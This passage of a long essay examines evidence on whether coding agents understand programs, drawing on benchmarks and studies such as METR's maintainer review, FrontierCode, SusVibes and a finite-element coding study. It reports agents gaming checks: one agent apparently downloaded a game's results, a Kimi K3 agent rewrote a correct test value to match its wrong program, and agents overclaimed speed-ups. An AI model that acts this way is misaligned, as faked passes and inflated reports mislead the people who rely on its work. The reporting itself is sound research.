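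The 2024 conclusion was therefore wrong about the random-walk network, but it still holds for the two trained on shortest paths, where the same method worked for only 13 and 17 percent of intersections. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers. But Beckmann and colleagues think the training data matter most, because efficient routes alone don't show what happens after a wrong turn. Similarly, Meta's team kept the agent's failed attempts in CWM's training data so that the model would also learn how the computer responds to mistakes.

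A user may not care why a coding agent failed, but the remedy depends on the cause. An agent that loses track of a variable can reread the file or run the program again. Rereading won't help much if the agent never learned how the parts of such programs fit together.

### What a capable agent must have learned

We can also infer what an agent must know from what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind for a simple environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

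The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in sequence, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The theorem covers any agent with a failure rate of *δ*, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who knows nothing about the environment can calculate an estimate *P̂* just by setting the agent goals and watching what it chooses. The error is limited by

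|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof works by inferring probabilities from the agent's choices between two outcomes. Suppose a payment service times out on 30 percent of requests, and an experimenter wants to learn this figure from an agent. The experimenter sets the goal "send 50 requests, and get either at most *r* timeouts or more than *r*", and the agent must commit to one of the two with its first action. If *r* is 0, "more than *r*" is much more likely to succeed. If *r* is 50, "at most *r*" is certain to succeed. As the experimenter raises *r*, a perfect agent will switch to "at most *r*" at 15, the median number of timeouts, and 15 out of 50 is 30 percent.

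An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has some error. Each request adds two sub-goals (send it, then get a particular result) and the opening bet adds one, which gives the goal a depth of 101. With a failure rate of 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of about 7 percentage points.

The formula allows much larger errors, relative to the true rate, for rare events. If the service also loses a payment once in a thousand requests, the same agent's error can be almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true rate. The agent could meet the theorem's standard and still act as if payments never got lost. Richens and colleagues point this out and also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities at all.

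Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that completely failed at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

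None of this shows that a particular language model has a good model of software. Someone would first have to show that it succeeds at long and varied goals in that environment, and a benchmark score is weaker evidence than the theorem requires. Real environments also violate the theorem's assumptions, since a shop can't always return to the state it was in before it sent a refund, and an accounting department can change its rules. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

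The theorem doesn't conflict with the taxi study, because a network that fails at the first few detours isn't a general agent in the theorem's sense. Succeeding at many long tasks requires a lot of knowledge of the surroundings, even though a narrow range of tasks may require little. Anyone who grants that coding agents can complete long and varied work will therefore find it hard to defend the strong form of the original premise, that these agents have no model of what they are working on. It is more plausible that their model is incomplete, particularly for events that are rare or that the agent has never had to deal with.

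### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

An agent can also write its model of something as a program, which it can then run and correct. The best test of this so far is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, notes that people can solve the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

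Rodionov gave a coding agent a harness that made it treat each game as something to explain:

1. The agent tries some actions and keeps a record of what appears on the screen.
2. It writes a Python program that should reproduce the game's behaviour.
3. A checker replays the recorded actions in the program and reports any difference from what really happened.
4. The agent plans a series of moves using the program, then carries them out in the real game. The harness stops it as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.
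5. From time to time, the harness tells the agent to simplify the program, replacing special cases with general rules.

This is much like Irwin's loop, except that the agent doesn't have to keep two mental models clear, because one is a file and a separate program makes the comparison.

The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12 percent with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29 percent with the slightly older GPT-5.4. Results varied a lot from game to game, and the older model did better on some. In an earlier version of the harness, Rodionov found that one agent had apparently downloaded a record of a game's results from the internet. Rodionov discarded the old runs and blocked such downloads before collecting these results.

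GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9 percent, according to OpenAI, compared with 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI ran the test in its own harness with two settings changed, and says the changes weren't aimed at this benchmark. Astra must have learned how the games worked in fewer moves than people usually need, whether it wrote its theories down as programs or kept them in its reasoning.

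This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't form a model of anything outside text. But experiments are easy in ARC-AGI-3. The games are small, the effects of a move appear immediately, the game shows when a level is complete, and a player who loses can retry the level. By contrast, an agent working on the refund code may not have permission to send test refunds to the accounting system.

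### When running the code is enough

Running a program usually gives a better answer than predicting what it will do. An agent can find out what Patch B returns for a $10.00 order by running it, which takes a fraction of a second. Richens and colleagues recall the roboticist Rodney Brooks's suggestion that the world is its own best model. This is often literally true of software, because the program is available, takes little effort to run, and can't be out of date. For much everyday work, then, it hardly matters whether a language model could have predicted the result. Later cases will show how well agents use such runs to test their own patches.

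A run only shows what happened with one input under one set of conditions. Suppose the refund code fails when a customer and a shop assistant request the same refund within the same second. Thousands of ordinary test runs might never produce that coincidence. An agent can write a test that forces the two requests to collide and see whether the code fails, but someone has to think of the collision first, and that takes a model of how the program could go wrong. According to the theorem, rare events like this are what a capable agent may have failed to learn.

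Other people's systems are a harder case, because an agent often can't experiment on them safely. A trial refund in the live accounts, for example, may move real money. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish environments that people can reset from live ones where actions are hard to undo. They point out that a short request to another program may affect a real bank or hospital. They think the evidence that agents can act in live environments is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify the results, and they want verification to rely on something other than the agent's own account of what it did.

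Simulated services can help agents if the people who build them know the relevant rule. Otherwise the agent has to predict how the real system will behave or ask someone. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. That would address part of Irwin's complaint about missing context, but not the gaps an agent never notices. Meta's team hoped that *CWM* would allow reasoning about code without access to a live environment. But its training traces left out everything beyond the program, so they don't directly help with the systems an agent is least able to run.

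Some effects also take months or years to appear, as the damage to group A's compiler did. An agent can speed up a few slow processes, for example by filling a test database with ten years' worth of orders to see whether refunds become too slow. But it can't test against next year's tax rules, or against the patch that a colleague will write in the spring assuming that all refund lines are equal. A person reviewing Patch B can't either, and has to rely on experience of what tends to change.

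## Patches that passed the tests, put before maintainers

Maintainers have that kind of experience with their own projects. Their verdicts on patches that passed automatic tests show how far passing falls short of meeting the requirement.

Most measurements of coding agents only check whether their patches pass automated tests. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task is based on a pull request that maintainers merged to resolve an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from just before the merge, and submits a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it.

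The grader runs the tests that came with the original pull request, which fail on the old code and must pass once the agent's patch is in place. It also runs tests that already passed on the old code, to see whether the patch has broken anything they cover. A patch counts as correct only if all of these tests pass. In the shop example, the issue would be the customer's complaint and the new test would be the maintainer's careless one, so Patch A, which overpays by two cents, would count as correct. ("Verified" means that people screened the tasks, partly to remove tests that would reject valid fixes.)

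### What four maintainers would have merged

In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of what maintainers think of such patches. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

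The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub much as they would any pull request, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. The projects' usual automatic checks no longer ran on code this old, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This request helped the agents, because maintainers would normally want tests.

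Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the grader. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed it, and checked this assumption using the 31 patches that had failed, which covered 27 tasks. The grader had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR measured how often they would accept a patch that was good enough by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted about 68 percent of them. METR treated the rejections as noise and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34 percent of tasks, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent. The grader's scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the grader.

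Suppose a model passes the grader on 60 tasks out of 100 and maintainers would merge its patch on 24, a raw gap of 36 points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives about 35, so the adjusted gap is 25 points. METR's actual averages were close to this, with a raw gap of 34.9 points and an adjusted gap of 24.2. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

The adjustment assumes that a good AI patch is as likely to be rejected by bad luck as a good human one. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the 68 percent could be off by about 13 points in either direction. In the invented example, that would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. Some reviewers may also have recognised the old human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse than they were. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but these problems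 are unlikely to account for all of it.

METR also asked the maintainers how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, then recounted, passing any patch that was at least 80 percent of the way there. About 85 percent of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still around half of what the grader had given them. Fussiness over final details therefore doesn't explain the gap either.

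The human baseline is also relevant to the last step of the argument against language models, that people must judge patches because models can't. Maintainers sent back about a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged. Standards may have changed since then, and reviewers may have been cautious because the automatic checks were missing. But some of these decisions must reflect ordinary disagreement between competent people. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90 percent of the way to being ready to merge, so most of the disagreement was probably over minor issues.

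When maintainers asked for changes, they gave their main reason. One possible reason was that the patch failed to fix the issue or contained bugs, which METR called a core functionality failure. Patch A would be an example. Other possible reasons were that the patch broke other code, or that it worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more passing patches that hadn't solved the problem. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4, though many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now drew complaints only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 did much worse than Anthropic's recent models.

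METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could account for the difference. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and five models are too few to support much of a trend.

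METR explicitly says its study did not find a limit on models' ability to meet a maintainer's standard. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested predates the change in coding agents that Andrej Karpathy placed in December 2025. METR also didn't ask any agent whether a maintainer would merge the patches. Judging that is a different skill from writing them, and closer to the one Conrad Irwin says models lack.

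### When the tests are wrong

A correct patch can also fail the tests. METR's small check found few such patches in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI found many in the benchmark that a lot of developers used next.

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified and grades patches in the same way. OpenAI had recommended it after deciding that Verified no longer gave useful results, partly because of contamination (models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions). On Pro's 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

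An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, coding agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

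Many of the faults make a correct patch fail. For example, if a refund test requires the spare cent to be on the last line, a patch that puts it on the first line fails even though it also refunds exactly $10.00. The instructions may also leave out a requirement that the hidden tests check but nobody could reasonably guess, or they may contradict the tests. Other tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch passes, as with Patch A. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the strict refund test is an incomplete oracle and the careless one is an unsound oracle. A single pass rate mixes the two kinds of error, and they don't reliably cancel out.

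OpenAI attributes much of this to how people work on pull requests. An author and a maintainer may discuss a change for weeks, then write tests that check the particular solution they agreed on. The benchmark includes those tests but not the discussion, which contained part of the requirement. A model that fails such a test may have correctly interpreted everything it was given. The pass rate of 80.3 percent is also suspicious. If about 30 percent of tasks are broken, a model with that score must be passing some of them, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses about a project's conventions, or memorization of the original fix.

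The agents could find these faults, contrary to the argument that models can't tell a good check from a bad one. They had plenty of evidence, since they could run the tests, search the project and read many failed attempts at the same task. If several quite different patches all fail because a test expects a function name that appears nowhere in the instructions, the fault isn't hard to see. The agents could also look at neighbouring code to see whether a careful engineer would have guessed the name from the project's conventions, which is a judgement about what the requirement was. Where the agents flagged a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs 74 percent of the time.

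The agents did less well on tests that check too little. They flagged this problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while it was the engineers' most common verdict in 9.4 percent. OpenAI attributes the difference to the agents' generally more cautious labelling. Lax tests are probably also harder to spot because, unlike overly strict ones, they produce no failures to investigate, so someone has to think of behaviour that no test covers. Judging by this audit, agents can assess many checks about as well as experienced engineers when a researcher reviews the results, but they seem weaker at noticing that a check is missing.

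OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, and wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Criteria written by maintainers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build a benchmark of 150 tasks from projects they maintain (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The developers spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. An agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, but it has to infer from the code what else the maintainer wants.

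Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero. Other patches are scored by how many criteria they meet, weighted by importance. The criteria cover whether the patch works and breaks nothing else, as well as several things that ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

One of these is the quality of the agent's own tests. FrontierCode runs them on the old code, where they must fail. This check removes tests that miss the reported fault entirely, but not tests that are merely lax. In the refund example, it would catch a test that records $9.99 as correct, because the old program passes it. It wouldn't catch the maintainer's careless test, which requires a refund of at least $10.00. The old program fails that test, as it should, but nearly all wrong patches that refund too much would pass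 it.

A maintainer can also limit a patch's scope by saying which files it may touch, how many lines it may change or which function it should stay inside. An agent might fix the missing cent by rewriting the code that splits prices for the whole shop. The refund would come to $10.00, but the maintainer would have to check every other part of the shop that splits a price, and could reasonably reject the patch.

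FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the maintainers' tests to details such as the names an agent has chosen, so that good patches aren't rejected for trivial reasons. The task authors also tested their own criteria by writing a deliberately lazy solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report 81 percent fewer false positives (bad patches that the grader accepts) than in SWE-Bench Pro.

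One task shows how demanding the criteria are. It comes from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The maintainer wanted a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the word "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for problems, and asked the agent to use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines. With an invented message from the shop, the maintainer wanted this:

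```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "Refund lines are unequal.\n"
              << "Tell the accounts team.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "Refund lines are unequal.\n";
std::cerr << "Tell the accounts team.\n";
```

The name `std::cerr` refers to standard error, so both versions print the same text today. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will send the whole warning there, but the second will send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. The criterion was a blocker, so these patches scored zero, although no test of the program's current output could distinguish the two versions. Additions to Peter Naur's compiler caused the same problem on a larger scale, because they worked but ignored the design.

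Cognition has a stake in how people measure coding agents, and it keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also stops outsiders from checking them. Language models also do part of the grading, by adapting tests, checking some scope limits and judging matters such as readability. Anyone who thinks models can't judge patches therefore has reason to distrust part of the score. But the maintainers decided what to look for, and checking a patch for one named fault is much easier for a model than judging whether the patch is good enough. In effect, the maintainers spent 40 hours turning their judgement about one change into checks that a machine can apply. This supports the view that good checks can stand in for understanding, though nobody would spend that long writing them for an ordinary pull request.

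### Scores on three versions

When FrontierCode appeared on 8 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on Diamond, its 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. A day later, Anthropic released results for Claude Fable 5, which scored 29.3 percent on Diamond. On the 100 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 46.3 percent.

Anthropic also published pass rates, the share of attempts that cleared every blocker. On the hardest set, Fable 5's pass rate was 30.2 percent, barely above its score of 29.3, so patches that cleared the blockers met almost all the other criteria by weight. The pattern was nearly the same for Opus 4.8, which had a pass rate of 14.5 percent and a score of 13.4. These models lost very few marks for minor points of style, and almost all for problems that maintainers considered serious enough to stop a merge. Such problems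 can concern design as well as behaviour, as the `LOG_WARNING()` case shows.

Cognition then revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision reports results for the full 150 tasks and the hardest 100, and scores any run as zero if the agent unfairly looked up a solution on the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, has 55 percent more projects and 43 percent more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

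| Version | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, hardest 50 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4 |
| 1.0, hardest 50 tasks | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3 |
| 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 |
| 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 |
| 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 |
| 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 |

The rise from 13.4 to 29.3 percent is a fair comparison because both models attempted the same tasks under the same criteria. The 45.5 percent score can't be fairly compared with the 13.4 percent because the tasks, criteria and rules had all changed. Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6 to 45.5 percent because version 2.0 is harder, not because the model got worse. Some models lost much more than others. xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6 to 28.6 percent, which widened its gap with Opus 5.5 from 7 points to about 17.

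Cognition's October table doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which now lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The nearest evidence on them comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. The tasks covered office work more broadly, not patches specifically, so the results are little evidence of how the two models would do on FrontierCode.

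Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets unstated conditions that it should be able to infer from the request and the code. For instance, a bug report may describe a fault in only one of the places where it occurs. If the shop's code for cancelled orders also rounds each item to the nearest cent, a thorough engineer who reads the complaint about refunds will fix both. Cognition writes that models still struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. This is close to Irwin's argument, although Cognition sells a coding agent and would presumably rather report the opposite.

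The same work turned up faults in human patches. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition often found edge cases that the original merged solutions had missed, and in 80 percent of tasks its reference solution now differs from the accepted pull request. In one task, an agent auditing the material found a security hole in the project's own code, which the maintainers had merged without noticing the problem. A person confirmed the hole, and Cognition told the maintainers.

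### Working code that isn't secure

Almost everyone who asks for a feature wants it to be safe from attackers, but hardly anyone says so. Brian Cantwell Smith's refrigerator specification also left a requirement unstated.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes around this gap. ("Vibe coding" means telling a model what you want and accepting its code with little review.) They looked for features that a person had written with a security hole and someone had later repaired. For each one, they restored the version of the project with the hole, had one agent delete the feature, and had another write a request for it that described only what it should do. A third agent checked each line of the repaired solution against the request, to make sure the request asked for everything a secure version would need. This gave 186 tasks, covering 79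 types of weakness.

Functional tests check that each patch makes the feature work, and security tests check that the old vulnerability is gone. Before using a task, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the original human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired version passed both. People also read every security test and rewrote any that depended on how the original fix was implemented.

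Zhao and colleagues give the example of GitPython, a library that lets Python programs use the version-control tool Git. The task is to add a method that copies a project from another location. Some options of Git's copying command can make it run another program. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to the command, the visitor may be able to run programs on the website's server. A secure method has to refuse the dangerous options. The agent is told to make the method "secure" but has to work out what it should be secure against.

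The best combination in the original experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness, produced working code for 57 percent of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for 11.8 percent. So 79.3 percent of its working solutions had a security hole. Zhao and colleagues tried asking agents to identify the likely weakness before starting and, in another trial, telling them what it was. Security improved somewhat, but the share of working solutions fell by about seven percentage points.

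Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025. The best figures for newer models come from Endor Labs, a security company whose public ranking extends SusVibes. Endor Labs tells agents to follow good security practice, so its version doesn't leave security entirely unstated. It also leaves out tasks with overly strict security tests and deducts points from agents that found or remembered the original fix. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from March 2026, and the others are from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, September 2026).

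| Model and harness | Working (%) | Working and secure (%) | Secure share of working patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9 | 11.2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6 | 20.1 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7 | 32.4 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2 | 36.9 | 42 |

In September, more than half of the two best models' working patches still had a security hole. In March, Opus 4.6 wrote working code about as often as Fable 5.1 did in September, but only about one in eight of its working patches was secure. Within six months, models became considerably better at writing secure patches, but not much better at passing the functional tests. Endor Labs puts the uncertainty of a single score at two or three points, far too little to explain the rise of more than 20 points in the last column. Changes to the ranking's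 methods over those months could account for some of the rise.

These percentages are not estimates of how often agents write insecure code in general, because every task involves a feature that someone has already implemented insecurely. They also don't show that people do better, since a person wrote the original version of each feature and, by design, all of those versions fail the security tests. People did eventually fix the vulnerabilities, after someone had found them.

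The patches all look finished, which makes it hard for a maintainer to tell which ones are secure. Writing for Endor Labs, Haynes (2026) argues in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that nobody can pick out the secure patches without reading all of them, and estimates that human review of Fable 5.1's run would cost roughly $7,800. This holds only if nothing cheaper than a person can sort the patches, which depends on how well agents can review them. Endor Labs sells security products, so it gains if customers worry about insecure patches.

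### House style or a missing requirement

Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others that models don't understand what people want. A reasonable test is whether the maintainer could have prevented the failure with a general rule written before anyone knew the task. If a rule such as "use the project's own error messages" would have been enough, the agent lacked information that a new human contributor would also have lacked.

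By this test, many of the complaints about quality in METR's study concern house style. A careful newcomer might have picked up more of the conventions from the code the agents were given, but a reviewer's comment would usually be enough to fix this. A patch that fails because a hidden test expects an unguessable name doesn't even show that the agent missed a convention, because the fault lies with the benchmark.

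METR's maintainers found patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, and patches that broke other code. Both are much stronger evidence. A rule to "solve the whole problem" adds nothing to the original request. A rule to "fix every instance" doesn't help with a bug that recurs elsewhere in the program either, because to follow it the agent must recognise that the code for cancelled orders contains the same mistake as the code for refunds, perhaps written quite differently. An agent that misses this has an incomplete understanding of the program or of the problem behind the customer's complaint.

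Security mostly belongs in this group too. In the 2025 experiments, naming the weakness to the agents didn't fix most of the insecure code, so the lack of a warning can't be the only cause. Endor Labs tells its agents to follow good practice, and most of their working patches still have vulnerabilities. The agents know a lot about security in general, but they often fail to see how an attacker could misuse the particular feature they are writing. Seeing this requires a model of the program's surroundings, including people who want the program to do something its owner doesn't.

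These results don't show that language models can't acquire the missing understanding. The share of working patches that were also secure roughly tripled between March and September, and Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the same maintainers' criteria. Such large changes would be surprising if the limit were inherent to language models.

The `LOG_WARNING()` patches are harder to classify. One line in the style guide about long messages would have prevented them, which suggests the problem was house style. The request also referred to messages that begin with "warning:", and the later lines of a long warning don't, so Opus 4.8 arguably did what it was told. But the maintainer had asked for all warnings to go through one function, which people usually want so that they can change how warnings work in one place. An engineer who had considered that purpose wouldn't have needed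 a style rule about long messages.

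## Agents that check their own patches

When an agent stops testing and submits a patch, it implicitly judges the patch sufficient, though METR never asked its agents for that judgment. The agent bases its decision on self-verification, meaning its own testing or review of the patch. Comparing that decision with whether the patch is actually sufficient is the most direct test of the claim that language models can't make this judgment.

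### A test changed to match the code

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested models on finite-element programs, which calculate how a structure bends, or what stresses arise in it, by dividing it into many small pieces and solving equations that link them. Each task had a detailed specification and a correct numerical answer. House style and unstated wishes hardly matter here, so a wrong verdict on whether the code is sufficient mostly reflects poor checking.

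The study gave 17 tasks to 15 models, with five attempts at each, and compared the results with those of a reference program. When the models had to write the whole program without running it, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 87.1 percent of attempts and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest, in 32.9 percent. The models also wrote tests for the same tasks. A test counted as a success only if it accepted the reference program and rejected versions with known faults. Here are five of the 15 models:

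| Model | Correct programs (%) | Successful tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1 | 49.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4 | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 74.3 |

Fable 5.1 wrote the best programs and the worst tests of these five, while Luna was a mediocre programmer and a good tester. Conrad Irwin was therefore right to treat writing code and judging it as different skills, but some models are better at the judging. (The test scores depend heavily on a few tasks. Fable's tests scored zero on one version of a vibration problem and 100 percent on another.)

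Six of the models then worked as agents in two harnesses, where they could run and revise their code. This raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 78.8 percent to about 85 percent in both harnesses. In the simpler one, Opus 5 had a 96.5 percent chance of getting at least one of three attempts right, but only a 77.1 percent chance of getting all three right. A reliable way to pick out a correct attempt would therefore raise the success rate considerably.

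The agents made 1,020 attempts and submitted a program in 926 of them. Of these programs, 249 (27 percent) were wrong, although the agent had checked every one in some way. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the checking failures into six kinds, which can overlap.

| What went wrong with the checking | Share of the 249 (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
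| The agent relied on general properties | 70.3 | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its method was right |
| The test and the program shared an error | 28.5 | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0 | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0 | Luna's last edit produced a negative value for a quantity that can only grow |
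| The test was too lenient to catch real errors | 4.4 | Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would pass |

These figures cover only failed submissions, and successful agents may have taken the same shortcuts and been lucky. The three judges that sorted the cases were language models. They agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest.

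An invented example shows how a test and a program can share an error. A metal bar springs back fully until the stress in it reaches 200 megapascals, when it is 0.1 percent longer than at rest. Its stiffness up to that point is 200,000 megapascals. Beyond it, the bar also stretches permanently, and a hardening parameter of 20,000 megapascals relates the extra stress to the permanent part of the stretch. When the bar is 0.3 percent longer, the stress is

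200 + 0.002 × (200,000 × 20,000) / (200,000 + 20,000) ≈ 236.4 megapascals.

An agent that applies the parameter to all the extra stretch gets 200 + 0.002 × 20,000 = 240. If it calculates the expected value for its test the same way, the test passes.

In the other, more troubling Kimi K3 case, the agent had to calculate the stress in a bar that has stretched permanently. It wrote a test with the correct expected stress, but its program returned a different number. The agent left the program unchanged and replaced the expected stress with a calculation that gave the same wrong answer. The test then passed, but the program failed three of the five benchmark checks.

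Irwin complained that when a test fails, models guess whether to fix the code or the test. That fits this case well, although the agent had the right answer at first and went wrong when choosing between two conflicting numbers. Of the 30 such cases, Kimi K3 accounted for ten, Claude Opus 5 for one and GPT-5.6 Sol for none.

Agents' reports on their own work can be unreliable outside benchmarks too. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested the speed-ups that agents had claimed in 23 rejected pull requests and confirmed only six.

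### Working back from the patch to the problem

An agent that rereads its patch with the bug report beside it will probably interpret the report as it did the first time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, tried to prevent this by hiding the report for part of the review. Their method, RETRACE, starts once the agent has a patch:

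1. The model reads the bug report and the record of the agent's work, but not the patch. It writes down the evidence the agent found, the reasoning and the intended repair.
2. The model reads the patch and the record, with the bug report removed, and infers what problem the patch solves.
3. It compares this inferred problem with the real report, and the patch with the intended repair.
4. If everything matches, the agent submits the patch. Otherwise the agent gets a plan for revising it, and the check repeats until the patch passes or the allowance of revisions runs out.

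Patch A rounds each refund up to $3.34. A model that hasn't seen the complaint might infer that the shop wants to avoid refunding less than an item's exact share of the price, but the customer complained that the total didn't match the payment. Comparing the inferred goal with the complaint could reveal the mistake, even though the careless test passes.

With GPT-5 mini, RETRACE raised the number of solved issues on SWE-bench Verified from 281 to 316 out of 500. With MiniMax M2.5, a stronger model, the number rose from 379 to 397. Li and colleagues also tested, with a similar budget, Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticises its patch against the original report. With both models, Self-Refine solved slightly fewer issues than the agent alone.

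A test of which parts of RETRACE mattered used GPT-5 mini on 120 of the issues. The agent alone solved 60. Adding either the reconstruction of its reasoning or the reconstruction of the problem alone raised this to 68, though each version solved six issues that the other missed. The full method solved 73.

Each figure comes from a single run, so luck could account for differences of a few issues. RETRACE's advantage over ordinary self-criticism also depends on the harness. In OpenHands, a different harness, Self-Refine raised GPT-5 mini's total from 45 to 64 of the 120 issues and RETRACE raised it to 68, so most of the gain there came from reviewing the patch at all. Still, hiding the report seems to help, and RETRACE does this without running tests or using a second model. It treats the report as the statement of what the patch should do, so it can't help when the report is vague or mistaken.

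### Orders to be hostile, and evidence from running the code

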